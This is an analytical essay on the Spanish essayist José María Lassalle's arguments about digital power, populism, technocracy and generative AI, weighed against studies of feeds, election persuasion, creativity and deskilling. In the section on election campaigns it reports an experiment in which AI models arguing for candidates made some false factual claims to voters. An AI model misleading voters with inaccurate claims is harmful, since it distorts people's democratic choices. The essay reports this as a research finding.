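# José María Lassalle's newspaper columns on generative AI, regulation and the EU AI Act

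## Lassalle's career and his writing on AI

José María Lassalle (born in Santander in 1966) is a Spanish essayist, law professor and former politician who writes about how digital technology affects liberal democracy. He sat in the Spanish parliament for the conservative People's Party for twelve years and ran the government's digital policy from late 2016 until the party lost power in June 2018. Since about 2019 he has argued in several books, and in columns for El País, La Vanguardia and other outlets, that democratic institutions and a humanist idea of the person should govern digital technology. He had developed much of this argument before ChatGPT existed, and generative AI, which writes text or makes images on request, became part of it fairly late.

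### From Locke to the digital agenda

Lassalle received his doctorate in law from the University of Cantabria in 1999 with a thesis on John Locke and the modern foundations of property. Dykinson published it as a book in 2001, and a second study of Locke followed in 2003. By then he had moved from research at Cantabria to a lectureship at the Charles III University of Madrid, and from there to the Fundación Carolina, a foreign ministry foundation, which he directed until 2004. He won a seat for Cantabria in that year's general election, which his party lost, and kept it through four more elections before giving it up in December 2016.

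Lassalle seems to have had doubts about the move at the time. In *José María Lassalle*, an interview for the magazine Ethic about the diaries he kept from 2001 to 2006, García Maldonado (2026) describes him as enjoying taking part in decisions but fearing he had sacrificed a vocation to do it.

Lassalle then held two government posts under the prime minister Mariano Rajoy. He became secretary of state for culture in December 2011, and struggled to pass a law on private patronage of the arts and to settle a long dispute over the rate of VAT on culture. In November 2016 Rajoy's government made him secretary of state for the information society and digital agenda, to define a new digital strategy for Spain. A secretary of state in Spain ranks just below a minister and has no seat in the cabinet. Some biographical notes overstate his rank. His author page on the Inter-American Development Bank's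 blog, for example, incorrectly lists him as a former minister of culture and digital agenda.

After leaving government, Lassalle went back to teaching. He worked at Esade, a business and law school in Barcelona, on technological humanism, the view that human dignity and judgement should set the purposes and limits of technology. He teaches the theory and philosophy of law at the Comillas Pontifical University in Madrid, and García Maldonado introduces him as holding that post in October 2026.

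### Why a scholar of Locke would care about data

In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), Locke held that every person has a property in their own person, and therefore in their labour and what they make with it. He also used "property" broadly, to cover life and liberty as well as possessions. Property in this sense keeps a person out of other people's power, and Locke thought that people set up governments to protect it.

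Personal data fits the scheme well. A phone or a search engine records where its user goes, what they read and whom they write to. The company that holds the record can use it to predict and, to some extent, steer the user's next choice. The user cannot see most of the record and may have no practical way to take it back. Someone trained on Locke will probably ask who has gained power over whom before asking what the data is worth.

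The second link is consent. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes described people handing their freedom to a sovereign in return for security. Locke replied that nobody can consent to another's absolute power over them, because nobody has that kind of power over their own life to give away. On this reasoning, clicking to accept terms and conditions could license particular uses of someone's data but not unlimited control. Lassalle coined "Ciberleviatán" for a present-day version of Hobbes's bargain, in which people give up democratic freedom in return for security and guidance from a data-based power. In a review of the book of that name, García Martínez quotes Lassalle's aim of describing a reconfiguration of power that weakens people's freedom and their capacity to decide.

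Applying Locke's account of property to data is still open to objection. Land has one occupier at a time, but a company can copy data endlessly without removing the original. Much personal data also belongs to more than one person, since every message has a sender and a recipient. If personal data were ordinary property, people short of money might sell most of it for a small payment and end up as exposed as before. EU law avoids this by treating the protection of personal data as a fundamental right.

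Lassalle's remedy is closer to the EU's approach than to a market in data. In an interview with the journalist Jaime de Althaus, the basis for Lampadia's *De demagogia, populismo y redes sociales*, he warned that big data without democratic control could become a "big brother". He wanted a "big deal" instead, a new constitutional pact on which to build a digital democracy. He therefore uses Locke to identify the problem, power without valid consent, and constitutional law to address it.

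### Generative AI, technocracy and populism

Generative AI learns from very large collections of human work. A language model such as the one behind ChatGPT trains on text by repeatedly predicting which fragment comes next. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and give useful answers. When a user types a request, the model builds its reply one fragment at a time.

Lassalle earlier criticised systems that affect what people see or receive. Social media algorithms rank posts that other people have written, and credit-scoring systems sort applicants. A generative model produces the essay, picture or advice itself, so it can take over work in which people used to exercise their own judgement. For a writer worried about freedom of decision, this is a related but different problem.

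Technocracy means rule by those who claim technical knowledge, in place of public deliberation. In its newer form, that claim rests on automated calculation. Diálogo Político's *El gobierno de los algoritmos* (2025) attributes its appeal to people's tendency to see algorithms as objective, and their assessments as fair, precise and free of any claim to power. This appearance of neutrality, more than any saving of time or money, gives automated decisions their legitimacy. But people choose the data, the goal and the acceptable rate of error, and those choices are political even when the arithmetic is flawless. Diálogo Político doubts that algorithms could run the whole political process with the efficiency their promoters promise or the legitimacy such a regime would need.

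Populism sets a single "people" against an elite and treats a leader as that people's direct voice. Technocrats trust experts and populists despise them, but both have little use for the slow democratic process in which parties, courts and newspapers disagree in public. If the people have a single will, or a calculation gives the one right answer, little is left to debate. This overlap explains how Lassalle could move from a book against populism to a book about data within two years.

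### The writings in order of time

The chronology below draws on no column read in full; his books, one lecture and several interviews stand in for them.

Lassalle was still in office when Debate, an imprint of Penguin Random House, published his *Contra el populismo* ("Against Populism") in 2017. Its subtitle describes populism as a postmodern totalitarianism. Íñigo Errejón, a theorist of populism and a politician of the left-wing party Podemos, reviewed the book in El País on 8 September 2017, under a headline that called it intellectual artillery.

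The Barcelona publisher Arpa published *Ciberleviatán* in 2019, with the subtitle "the collapse of liberal democracy in the face of the digital revolution". In an interview published in La Vanguardia on 25 May that year, Lassalle said that the digital revolution was destroying the French Revolution. The book's chapter titles start with a "data tsunami" and go on to "assisted freedom" (his phrase for choice so guided by algorithms that people lose the habit of deciding for themselves) and the algorithm as a law without Law. The fifth of the seven chapters is about robots, and the last calls for a liberal uprising. In his prologue, the Mexican historian Enrique Krauze compares Lassalle to Orwell and calls the book prophetic.

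Lassalle also connected digital power with authoritarian politics early on. In an interview for La Voz de Galicia on 28 February 2020, Montero (2020) asked whether "the digital revolution is demolishing democracy" would make a good headline, and Lassalle agreed. He said that a technological authoritarianism was serving a new kind of populism that would openly present dictatorship as a form of democracy. His concern about an alliance between digital power and strongman politics predates ChatGPT by almost three years, so it cannot be a late reaction to generative AI or to the closeness between technology executives and the US government since 2025.

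Arpa published *El liberalismo herido* ("Wounded Liberalism"), a defence of freedom against nostalgia for authoritarianism, in 2021. It opens with the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January of that year, and the tsunami it describes is now a populist one. Technology has a smaller place than in the 2019 book. Lassalle covers culture wars, the "total market" and the "authoritarian turn" before a chapter on a "coup d'état 4.0", and leaves technological humanism to the tenth and final chapter, which is about twenty pages long. *Un liberalismo para el siglo xxi* (2022), a review of the three books together, treats them as a single project to restate liberal theory for an age of financial globalisation before the populist wave becomes irreversible. That reading fits the first and third books best, because in the second the threat comes at least as much from the companies that hold the data.

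AI became Lassalle's main subject in *¿Puede la inteligencia artificial desplazar la creatividad?* ("Can artificial intelligence displace creativity?"), a lecture he gave at the Inter-American Development Bank in Washington on 2 December 2022. OpenAI had released ChatGPT only two days earlier, so he is unlikely to have built the lecture around it. He closed by calling for regulation through neurorights, a set of proposed legal rights that would protect mental privacy, identity and free decision from technology. He also wanted an education that gives people critical tools and keeps them in intellectual command of the machines. He warned of a "logic of substitution" that might accompany the pursuit of strong or general AI, meaning systems able to match people across most mental tasks.

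In *Ciberleviatán* (2019), Lassalle worried mainly that algorithms would guide human choices. By the end of 2022, his main worry was that machines would replace human creators, and he was already calling for laws as part of the answer. The EU was then still negotiating the AI Act, which sets duties for AI systems according to their risk. It adopted the act in 2024.

*Civilización artificial* ("Artificial Civilisation") was published that same year, and Letras Libres (2024) listed it in its June book pages. It is Lassalle's first book with AI as its main subject. In the introduction, he asks whether AI will be humane or nihilist. Lassalle (2024) describes AI as a technology that began seven decades ago as an attempt to imitate human intelligence and whose only aim now is to surpass it. He still writes about the companies and populists of his earlier books, but he also asks the more philosophical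 question of what a civilisation wants such machines for.

By 2026 interviewers were also asking Lassalle about subjects other than AI. *Europa no puede construir su futuro sobre la exclusión y la homogeneidad* (Helft, 2026), an interview that the Argentine newspaper La Nación published on 15 August, deals mainly with migration after events in Ceuta, the Spanish city on the North African coast. In it, Lassalle argued for a rational migration policy, reached by agreement and leading to more open societies, and also warned about AI.

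## Lassalle's warning about technology companies, technocracy and populism

Soon after *Ciberleviatán* came out, Lassalle (2019) turned its argument into a column, published in El País on 30 June 2019. He asked why liberals, who seemed to have won for good in 1989, were losing ground to populists across the West, and he attributed this to fear. He argued that liberalism had begun as a defence against fear, with toleration protecting religious dissenters from an all-powerful sovereign and property rights protecting what they owned. Fear had now returned in a technological form, he wrote, because people dreaded a future without work, under an artificial intelligence that would neutralise the spontaneity of human action.

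Lassalle blamed an unregulated "cognitive capitalism", an economy that makes its money from knowledge and data. He said that "untouchable monopolies" ran it and that it was replacing human freedom with algorithms, without democratic control or public debate. He argued that anxious people want order and populists promise it quickly, while liberals are at a disadvantage because they believe in deliberation, which is slow. He ended the column by warning that the idea of progress could lead to a totalitarian dystopia "by acclamation", with people cheering for it.

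Lassalle's argument is weakest where it links algorithms to votes. He relies on *National Populism*, by Roger Eatwell and Matthew Goodwin, to describe the mood of Western societies. But *National Populism* traces the populist revolt mainly to distrust of politicians, rapid ethnic change, a sense of economic loss and weakening party loyalties, and these trends began well before the smartphone. Lassalle treats the digital revolution as a hidden cause of them all, but his column gives no way to distinguish voters who fear algorithms from voters who fear for their wages. Mas Ivars (2025), in *EE UU*, gives technology a smaller role. She attributes the decline of American democracy to both technology and the free-market policies that began under Reagan, which together concentrated wealth and political power in very few hands.

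Lassalle later made the economic side of his warning more specific. Harmon (2024), a consultancy report, quotes him as saying that liberal democracy's crisis has much to do with the arrival of AI and the fear that it will undermine the middle classes. This version is easier to test because, if he is right, populists should be gaining more support among office workers whose jobs AI threatens than among similar workers whose jobs look safe.

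### The pandemic and the privatised Ciberleviatán

Lassalle gave his fullest explanation of how technology companies gain their power in a lecture to the Cercle d'Economia, a Barcelona business forum, on 6 May 2020. Spain was in lockdown, and he spoke online in a series made possible by the telecoms company Telefónica. *Humanismo tecnológico o deshumanización* (Lassalle, 2020) starts from the hours that people were then spending in front of screens. He argued that each hour of work, shopping or conversation added to a record so precise that it almost replicated the person. Anyone with the right algorithms could infer from it what people thought, felt or needed, and the record would also train better machines. He added that people were handing over this data during an emergency, without legal safeguards.

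Lassalle was struck that the state had just shown enormous physical power by confining a whole country to its homes, yet seemed to be losing control of the online world. He concluded that liberal democracy could turn into a technological dictatorship serving a "privatised Ciberleviatán". He placed this danger at the end of a series of shocks that had each made democracy less credible. In his account, the attacks of 11 September 2001 took away people's security, the 2008 crisis their prosperity and the pandemic their health.

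Habit is the other half of the process. In the March 2020 newspaper interview *A pandemia fortalece sobretudo as corporações tecnológicas e a economia de plataformas*, Vallín (2020) asked Lassalle whether the crisis would damage freedoms in the long run. Lassalle replied that it would not do so directly, but that people might get used to a permanent state of exception and come to find authoritarian rules reasonable. The lockdown also suggests why a power that doesn't answer to voters might look more dependable than democracy, since deliveries arrived and video calls worked while governments argued over masks.

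One of the lecture's warnings has held up badly on surveillance but rather well on corporate power. Lassalle feared that contact-tracing apps, such as those that the European consortium PEPP-PT was promoting, would store people's contacts centrally and, combined with GPS, could be used to identify people in anonymous data. Spain's app, Radar COVID, instead used Bluetooth, kept the record of contacts on each phone and ran on a system from Apple and Google that barred such apps from collecting location. The government closed it in 2022, and the surveillance he feared did not come about through the app. But two American companies had decided how elected governments could build a public health tool on their phones, and France, which wanted a centralised design, failed to change their minds.

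### Assisted freedom

In his 2020 interview with Montero, Lassalle illustrated assisted freedom with everyday cases. A streaming service suggests what its customer will probably like, and the customer accepts. A self-driving car, he said, will go further by prescribing behaviour rather than predicting it. It will plan journeys around its owner's work and diary, and its decision will prevail if the owner departs from the plan. He thought that people lose the freedom to make mistakes in this process, and they find out what they like partly by choosing badly.

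His other example was credit cards. An algorithm decides who gets one based on the applicant's means and digital footprint, and in the United States, he said, not having a card means not existing. He compared the footprint to original sin as Calvinists understand it, a guilt that no confession removes.

These examples show different things. A viewer can ignore the suggestions and search for another film, and friends and librarians have always narrowed people's choices too. The applicant for credit can't overrule the lender, and that power would be just as troubling if the applicant had fully kept the habit of making decisions. The streaming example needs evidence that people who take suggestions for years become worse at choosing or stop trying, and Lassalle gave Montero none.

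An experiment on Elon Musk's platform X offers some evidence, at least for politics. In *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm*, Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned American users to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched to the algorithmic feed became more conservative on several issues. Those who switched away from it did not shift back as much, apparently because they still followed the activist accounts it had led them to. This is close to what Lassalle means, since the algorithm's guidance continued to affect users after they stopped using it. Neither switch significantly changed which party users identified with or how much they disliked the other side.

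Others in Spain share a narrower version of this worry. Esteban García (2026), in *Carme Artigas*, quotes Spain's former secretary of state for digitalisation and AI as calling the freedom to form one's own opinion the great right under threat from AI. That freedom is probably a better focus for concern than assisted freedom as a whole, since poor choices about things like films don't threaten a democracy's survival.

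### Monopolies, oligarchs and sovereigns

Lassalle's "untouchable monopolies" are more exactly a technology oligopoly, in which a few companies control the data, computing power and platforms on which others depend. In a review of *Ciberleviatán*, García Martínez counted five technology companies among the world's most valuable in 2019 and seven by December 2020. Market value alone doesn't show political power. In *Tecnología y poder*, the political scientist Fernando Vallespín explains more of the connection by looking at what the owners hold. Musk has X, Mark Zuckerberg has Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, Jeff Bezos has the Washington Post, and Larry Ellison's family has Paramount. Microsoft is the main investor in OpenAI and Amazon in Anthropic, and all of them rely on Nvidia's chips. Vallespín thinks this mixture of technology, media and finance is new in democracies. Rich people have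 always lobbied governments, but these owners also own much of the space where the public discusses what governments do.

Vallespín also takes the owners' ideas more seriously than Lassalle does in the column and the lecture. He describes a radical individualism that casts the entrepreneur as a hero and the regulating state as a parasite. He cites the investor Peter Thiel, who wrote in 2009 that he no longer believed that freedom and democracy were compatible. Vallespín doubts that this amounts to a coherent doctrine, because its proponents adjust it to suit their business interests.

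Antonio Diéguez (2026), in *Contener a Silicon Valley y otros empeños difíciles*, also argues that the danger lies in people, namely the elite that controls AI. He says this elite stirs up fear of an apocalypse so that governments will leave it alone rather than regulate it. Lassalle's 2019 column treats fear of a future under AI as the hidden cause of liberalism's collapse. If Diéguez is right, spreading that fear further could serve the companies Lassalle wants to restrain. Zuboff (2026), in *They steal our data, they steal our democracy*, also holds a group of corporate leaders responsible for democratic collapse, and wants to abolish their business practices as earlier generations abolished child labour. Lassalle has generally asked for new rights and rules instead.

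The name "Ciberleviatán" raises a further difficulty. Dorneles (2025), in *Metamorfose do Leviatã*, works from the hypothesis that Hobbes's sovereign has mutated into an algorithmic one that is invisible and refers only to itself. But Hobbes's sovereign was useful because everyone knew whom to obey and there was no appeal beyond him. Half a dozen companies that compete with one another, pay fines and lose court cases are not sovereign in this sense. Their users still depend on them heavily, which may be harmful enough in itself. "Leviathan" works better as a warning about where that dependence could lead than as a description of who rules now.

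### Carl Schmitt and democracy by adhesion

The danger described so far is mostly technocratic and works best on passive people. Lassalle also warns of a populist danger, which needs people to be excited. In the lecture he described a "cyberpopulism" that spreads conspiracy theories through social networks until many people can no longer tell fact from fiction. Hannah Arendt had called such people the ideal subjects of totalitarian rule. In the interview with Montero he blamed the loss of intermediaries such as newspapers, saying that a flat-earther's blog is now about as easy to find as a New York Times editorial. A leader can then speak directly to people who trust nobody else.

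Lassalle drew on Carl Schmitt, the German jurist who joined the Nazi Party in 1933, to explain how this could pass for democracy. In the 1920s Schmitt argued that democracy was separate from liberalism, which he identified with parliaments, discussion and secret ballots. He defined democracy as the unity of rulers and ruled, and thought a people could show its will by acclamation, or shouting yes to a leader, as well as by voting. On this definition a dictatorship could be democratic. Lassalle called this democracy "by adhesion" and expected the new populists to claim it openly. His 2019 phrase about a dystopia by acclamation fits the same idea, although that column does not mention Schmitt.

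Lassalle then argued that the first attempt failed because fascist regimes never managed to militarise society completely or eradicate opposition. He said that a regime could now use digital surveillance to locate its potential opponents, and that it would need no uniforms because people would conform to the standards of social networks by themselves. His explanation of the failure is doubtful, since Hitler's regime crushed most organised opposition at home without computers and was brought down by foreign armies. Better surveillance may make a dictatorship easier to run, and perhaps harder to overthrow from within, but the history of the 1930s does not show that fascism failed for lack of it.

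In his 2021 book *El liberalismo herido*, Lassalle used a less extreme model, the French historian Pierre Rosanvallon's "democradura". This is an illiberal government that keeps the appearance of a democracy. This model fits the present better than a return to the 1930s because it allows for elections that the leader might still lose.

### Can the two dangers work together?

Populism and technocracy can clearly work together in some ways. A populist leader and a technology company both gain when courts, regulators and newspapers grow weaker. The company has data about what influences people, and the leader can protect the company from regulation. But Schmitt would have seen a conflict. In a 1929 lecture he attacked the belief that technology could provide neutral ground and end political struggle. He defined the sovereign as whoever decides when the normal rules no longer apply. A government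 that really followed calculations would constrain its leader, and it would not be a technocracy if the leader could override them whenever it suited him.

Donald Trump's second term is the obvious test of Lassalle's warning. Owners of technology companies sat in the front rows at the inauguration in January 2025. Vallespín writes that they gained tax advantages, huge investment in AI infrastructure and, through Musk's cost-cutting programme DOGE, access to government databases on American citizens. But he also reports tension between the owners' wish to dismantle the state and the conservatism of Trump's wider movement. He takes the break between Trump and Musk over DOGE as a sign that the owners can impose little of their programme.

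Writers who watched the same ceremony disagree about who was in charge. Dasgupta, in *Trump Is Only a Symptom*, sees the owners as a form of political organisation ready to compete with the American state. Ferreras (2026), in *From Hitler’s Industrialists to Trump’s Tech Bros*, saw them clap "like obedient schoolchildren". Varoufakis (2025), in *Musk, Trump and the Broligarchs’ novel hyper-weapon*, considers their campaign money a superb investment, since they spent a few hundred million dollars and gained hundreds of billions when their shares rose after the election. FUHEM's *El auge de los tecnotiranos* (2026) attributes most of the support to opportunism, appeasement or fear, but also traces the turn to a much older culture of racial hierarchy and militarism in Silicon Valley.

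Cédric Durand argues in New Left Review that the realignment is a real historical break, but that Trump does not aim to centralise authority in the state. If he is right, Lassalle's word "privatised" was well chosen, and the comparison with interwar fascism, which wanted the state to absorb everything, was less so. The evidence fits a bargain better than a merger, since each side wanted fewer checks on itself and they fell out over who should have final authority. Lassalle was right to expect the alliance, but he seems to have underestimated how unstable it would be.

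Algorithms may also help populists less than Lassalle supposes. Cayuela Gally (2026), in *Fernando Vallespín*, quotes Vallespín as saying that polarisation in Spain is a construction and runs from the top down. Politicians who set out to divide a country can do so through speeches. Ranking algorithms spread their message further, but removing the algorithms would not remove the politicians or their motives.

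### AI in election campaigns

If AI helps bind voters to leaders, election campaigns are a natural place to look for evidence. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (Nieman Lab, 2026), citing the journalism institute Poynter, reports that spending on these ads in the 2026 US midterms was over 3,000 times the 2024 figure. About 90% of the ads came from groups affiliated with the Republicans. The multiple is so large partly because 2024 spending was very low, at most about $62,000 by these figures. Even so, campaigns went from hardly using the technology to using it routinely within two years.

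The spending does not show that the advertisements persuaded anyone. Campaigns would have bought much of the same airtime for ads made with cameras and actors, so the $187 million is not extra exposure. They also spend most where a race is close, so a narrow win in an expensive district is no evidence that the ads caused it. To measure persuasion, researchers have to show an ad to randomly chosen voters and compare them with similar voters who did not see it.

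Conventional political ads usually have very little effect on vote choice. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The Small Effects of Political Advertising*, ran 59 randomised experiments with 49 advertisements and about 34,000 people, and found an average effect of under one percentage point. An AI-generated video shown in the same slot might have a larger effect, but being made with AI doesn't guarantee that.

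Conversation looks more persuasive. Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, randomly assigned people to talk to a language model that argued for a leading candidate in the US, Canadian or Polish election. A model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters nearly four points towards her on a 100-point scale, more than video ads typically achieve, and the effects in Canada and Poland were larger. Real campaigns would struggle to match this, because few voters will have a long conversation with a chatbot for a candidate they oppose.

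The way the models persuaded people is a problem for Lassalle's account of populism, because he expects technology to influence people through fear and anger. These models relied mainly on facts and evidence and made little use of sophisticated psychological tricks. Some of the "facts" were false, and models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. Still, a voter in such a conversation is listening to reasons, some of them bad, which is very different from joining a crowd that acclaims its leader.

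## Lassalle's view of generative AI and human judgement

Generative AI works in language and images, which people also use to think and argue, so someone who delegates an essay to it may also delegate the judgement needed to write it. Similarly, a voter who asks a chatbot to make the case for a candidate has handed over part of the judging.

The Spanish press began covering ChatGPT immediately. González-Arias and López-García (2023) studied the opinions that five newspapers, including El País, published in its first 100 days. The need to regulate and control AI made up 22.9% of the points of view they recorded, compared with 6.9% for education and 6% for work. El País paid more attention than the other four to what ChatGPT could do and to its effect on jobs. Journalists and others who wrote the articles, researchers and company representatives made up 88% of the voices, while Spanish politicians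 made up less than 1%. Lassalle shared the common call for regulation, but his background in law and government was unusual in this debate.

Lassalle explained his reasoning at greater length in his Washington lecture of December 2022 and in his 2024 book, *Civilización artificial*. The lecture does not mention ChatGPT. In his review of the book in Letras Libres' *Libros* (2024), Ricardo Dudda notes that Lassalle leaves aside popular tools such as ChatGPT and Midjourney to write about AI more broadly. Applying either text to chatbots therefore requires some inference.

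### Assistance and replacement

The Inter-American Development Bank published the lecture on its blog. Lassalle described the spread of the internet and automated work, and the growth of data from 2 zettabytes in 2010 to 67 in 2020 (a zettabyte is a trillion gigabytes). He argued that no person or group could manage this much data, so companies that depend on it were building increasingly autonomous AI. He gave 2050 as the target date for a strong AI that would understand its surroundings, form intentions and create. He expected its developers to need a record of human thought, including emotions, and to collect it in immersive environments such as the metaverse. In his account, the resulting AI would copy human intelligence and gradually replace people in creative professions.

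Developers took a much shorter route, training language models on text people had already written and image generators on existing pictures, without recording anyone's neural activity. Lassalle was right that creative work was at risk, but wrong about what had prevented machines from doing it.

Lassalle argued firmly that people should not want AI to cross this frontier. He could not imagine a future without machines or one without human beings, and he wanted workplaces where the two complement each other. People would keep the lead in creativity "in its broadest sense", with help from neurorights and a critical education.

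Lassalle forecast rapid automation, saying that machines did 33% of work in 2020 and would do 47% by 2025. These figures match a survey of employers in the World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2020*. In the 2023 edition, employers put the machines' share at 34% and expected it to reach 42% by 2027. Employers had overestimated how fast they would automate, at least before generative AI spread.

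The line between assistance and replacement is also harder to draw than the lecture suggests. A novelist who wants ten ideas for a plot and a publisher who wants a finished novel can use the same model. A workable test is whether someone still judges the result and could have changed it, but assistance that passes this test can still do harm. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser gave some writers story ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated these writers' stories as more creative on average, and the least creative writers gained most. But the stories were also more alike, even though each writer stayed in charge. Lassalle's contrast misses this loss of variety because it concerns only what happens between people and machines.

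### A humane or a nihilist AI

The subtitle of *Civilización artificial* presents the human dilemma as a choice between wisdom and substitution. Lassalle frames his introduction with a question from the Italian writer Claudio Magris, who asked whether civilisation would fight nihilism or carry it to its final consequences. Nihilism here means technology that keeps gaining power to change things without any purpose for the changes. Lassalle calls AI the most perfect product of this "will to power". A humane AI would serve a higher purpose that people had chosen for it.

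Lassalle treats AI as inevitable, so for him the choice is what kind of AI to have. Dudda quotes him as arguing that people should think about what they want these systems for instead of demanding bans. This makes him less hostile to technology than words like "nihilist" suggest.

Lassalle says that technologists know how to take AI further but do not see the dangers in its utopian and utilitarian origins. He traces these origins to an English tradition, beginning with Bacon and Hobbes, that valued knowledge of nature for the power it gives. The tradition continues through Locke and Bentham to Alan Turing, whose 1950 paper proposed a test for machine intelligence. Locke's inclusion is striking because Lassalle is a Locke scholar. Lassalle contrasts the experts "who assert" with the wisdom of those who ask questions and have learned from the humanities to doubt.

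This contrast is too simple. Turing opened his paper by asking whether machines can think, and many of the best-known warnings about AI have come from people who build it. The contrast also raises a political difficulty, because Lassalle objects to technocracy for letting people with special knowledge take decisions that belong to the public. If governing machines requires wisdom, philosophers could claim the same privilege. His case is more consistent if wisdom means a habit of questioning that the whole public can practise, and Dudda does read the book as a defence of democratic governance.

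The dilemma of wisdom or substitution also conflates three claims that could be true or false separately: that machines lack understanding or wisdom, that people lose the abilities they delegate, and that developers aim to replace people.

### Whether machines lack understanding or wisdom

In the lecture, Lassalle said that AI could recognise emotions very precisely but could not act from them, and had not yet reached human creativity proper. By 2024 he was writing that AI already surpasses people in "combinatory, exploratory and transformational" aspects of cognition. The philosopher Margaret Boden, whom he cites in the same passage, used these words for three kinds of creativity: combining familiar ideas in new ways, exploring what an existing style or set of rules allows, and changing the rules so that new ideas become possible. In Boden's terms, Lassalle had accepted that machines could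 be creative.

The concession helps Lassalle answer an objection from Javier Jurado, a colleague at Comillas. In *Por una aproximación humanista no reaccionaria a la IA*, Jurado González (2023) criticises humanists who defend human uniqueness with weak arguments. Out of courtesy he does not name them, and he does not single out Lassalle. Some of them appeal to the Latin root of "intelligence", which cannot settle what a neural network can do. Others say that only humans have emotions, learn by watching or spend time teaching. Jurado replies that emotions are biological adaptations with clear precedents in other animals, and that chimpanzees and even bumblebees learn by imitation.

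He compares this defence to the habit of using God to fill gaps in scientific knowledge, which leaves God a smaller role with every discovery. People who base human dignity on what machines cannot yet do will likewise have to narrow their claims as machines improve. Jurado does not think that machines have caught up with humans. He thinks the hard questions are how symbols get their meaning and why there is conscious experience, and he recommends suspending judgement on what we do not know.

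The objection mostly doesn't apply to Lassalle, because he expects AI to surpass the human brain and even develop mental states. His remark about emotions in the lecture comes close to the argument Jurado attacks, but he limited it to AI "so far" and asked what would happen tomorrow. His appeal to wisdom is more vulnerable to the objection. If he means that no machine could ever doubt or ask a good question, he is relying on one more supposed limit of machines that he would have to defend. He would do better to argue that people should set the purposes of AI because they have to live with the results, which would hold however clever machines became.

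Other critics made stronger claims about what language models could never do. In a 2023 essay, Noam Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull argued that programs like ChatGPT find patterns in data, whereas human minds look for explanations. The essay appears in Spanish in Fundéu Argentina's *La inteligencia artificial en el periodismo y los medios*. The philosopher Luciano Floridi, in *La IA como agencia sin inteligencia* (Letras Libres, 2023), described such systems as able to act without being intelligent. Models that do well on familiar problems but fail when a problem needs a new idea would support these views, while a model that produced a new idea and correctly explained why it works would count against them.

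One came from mathematics in October 2026. The problem called 3-SAT starts with a list of conditions, each of which can be met in three ways, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values meets every condition. With *n* variables there are 2ⁿ combinations to try. Computer scientists knew faster methods than trying them all, but the number of steps still grew exponentially with *n*. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi formulated in 1999, no method could avoid this exponential growth.

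Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) refuted the hypothesis with a method whose core an internal Claude model had found on 16 October with no human input. The exponent, o(n), grows more slowly than *n*, so on large enough problems the method takes fewer steps than any method whose steps grow exponentially. OpenAI's AI also refuted the hypothesis, in work released on 26 October. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports that OpenAI's refutation came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

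After this, it is hard to maintain that such systems only rearrange what people have told them. Many results in computer science relied on the assumption that no such algorithm existed, and a proof shows why a method works. Someone could still insist that understanding requires consciousness, but then no theorem could count as evidence, and the claim would no longer predict anything about what machines can do.

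The result has much less bearing on wisdom, because two people had posed the question decades earlier and everyone agreed on what would answer it. People disagree about the goals of governing AI, and no computer can check the answer. A fairer test would be whether a system can detect when someone has given it a bad goal, and whether people on different sides of a dispute still think its advice was good years later. Passing would weaken Lassalle's contrast between wisdom and technical skill, but it would not by itself give the system a right to decide.

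### Whether people lose the abilities they delegate

In the introduction to his book, Lassalle predicts that a general AI will take over many tasks and deprive people of the capacity to do them. This could mean that people lose the job or that they lose the skill, and only the second is a claim about judgement. To test that claim, researchers need to compare people who have relied on AI with similar people who have not, while neither group is using it. Worse results among those who had relied on AI would support the claim, while equal results would weaken it.

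Research on students is limited compared with the public debate about it. *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (Education Week, November 2026) reported on a Stanford review that found only 52 of 1,686 papers could test cause and effect. The review found that students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

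In one of the clearest experiments, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues studied nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey as they practised mathematics (*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, 2025). Students with an ordinary GPT-4 chat solved 48% more of the practice work correctly than those without AI, but then scored 17% worse in an exam without it. A version that gave hints designed with teachers raised practice scores even more and largely removed the later harm. The harm therefore depended on whether students could use the model to avoid thinking. This supports Lassalle's preference for assistance over replacement better than it supports a general warning about AI.

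These students were still acquiring a skill, but Lassalle also fears that people will lose skills they already have. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked for such a loss among experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In examinations done without AI, doctors found potentially precancerous growths 28.4% of the time before the centres introduced AI that helps to spot them, and 22.4% of the time afterwards. The researchers did not assign doctors at random, so a change in patients or workload may explain some of the fall. The AI also recognised images and did not generate text. Even so, the drop is large enough to take deskilling seriously.

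Floridi has a partial answer for education. After ChatGPT summarised the *Divine Comedy* for him in fifty words, he proposed that students should learn to write good requests and check the results, instead of writing summaries themselves. This would replace one skill with another, as calculators did. But checking a summary takes some knowledge of the poem and some practice at deciding what matters in it. Students who have never summarised anything may not notice what the machine left out. Lassalle's worry is most convincing here, where people can't supervise the machine without the skill they have delegated to it.

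### Whether developers want to replace people

Others share Lassalle's suspicion that replacement is the goal. Peña-López's *Contracte social i IA* (2025) lists three threats to the foundations of society: technology without a purpose, a materialist utilitarianism, and the ambition to copy and eventually replace human abilities. OpenAI's own definition of general AI, which Movia quotes in *A hombros de ¿delirantes?* as AI that surpasses people at most economically valuable tasks, gives this suspicion some support.

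That sets a standard of performance, and a company could pursue it to sell tools to workers or to sell their employers a substitute. Firms would give better evidence of an aim to replace people if they based prices on the wages a customer would save, or removed a human role even when keeping it gave better results. Giving up revenue to keep people in charge would be evidence against that aim.

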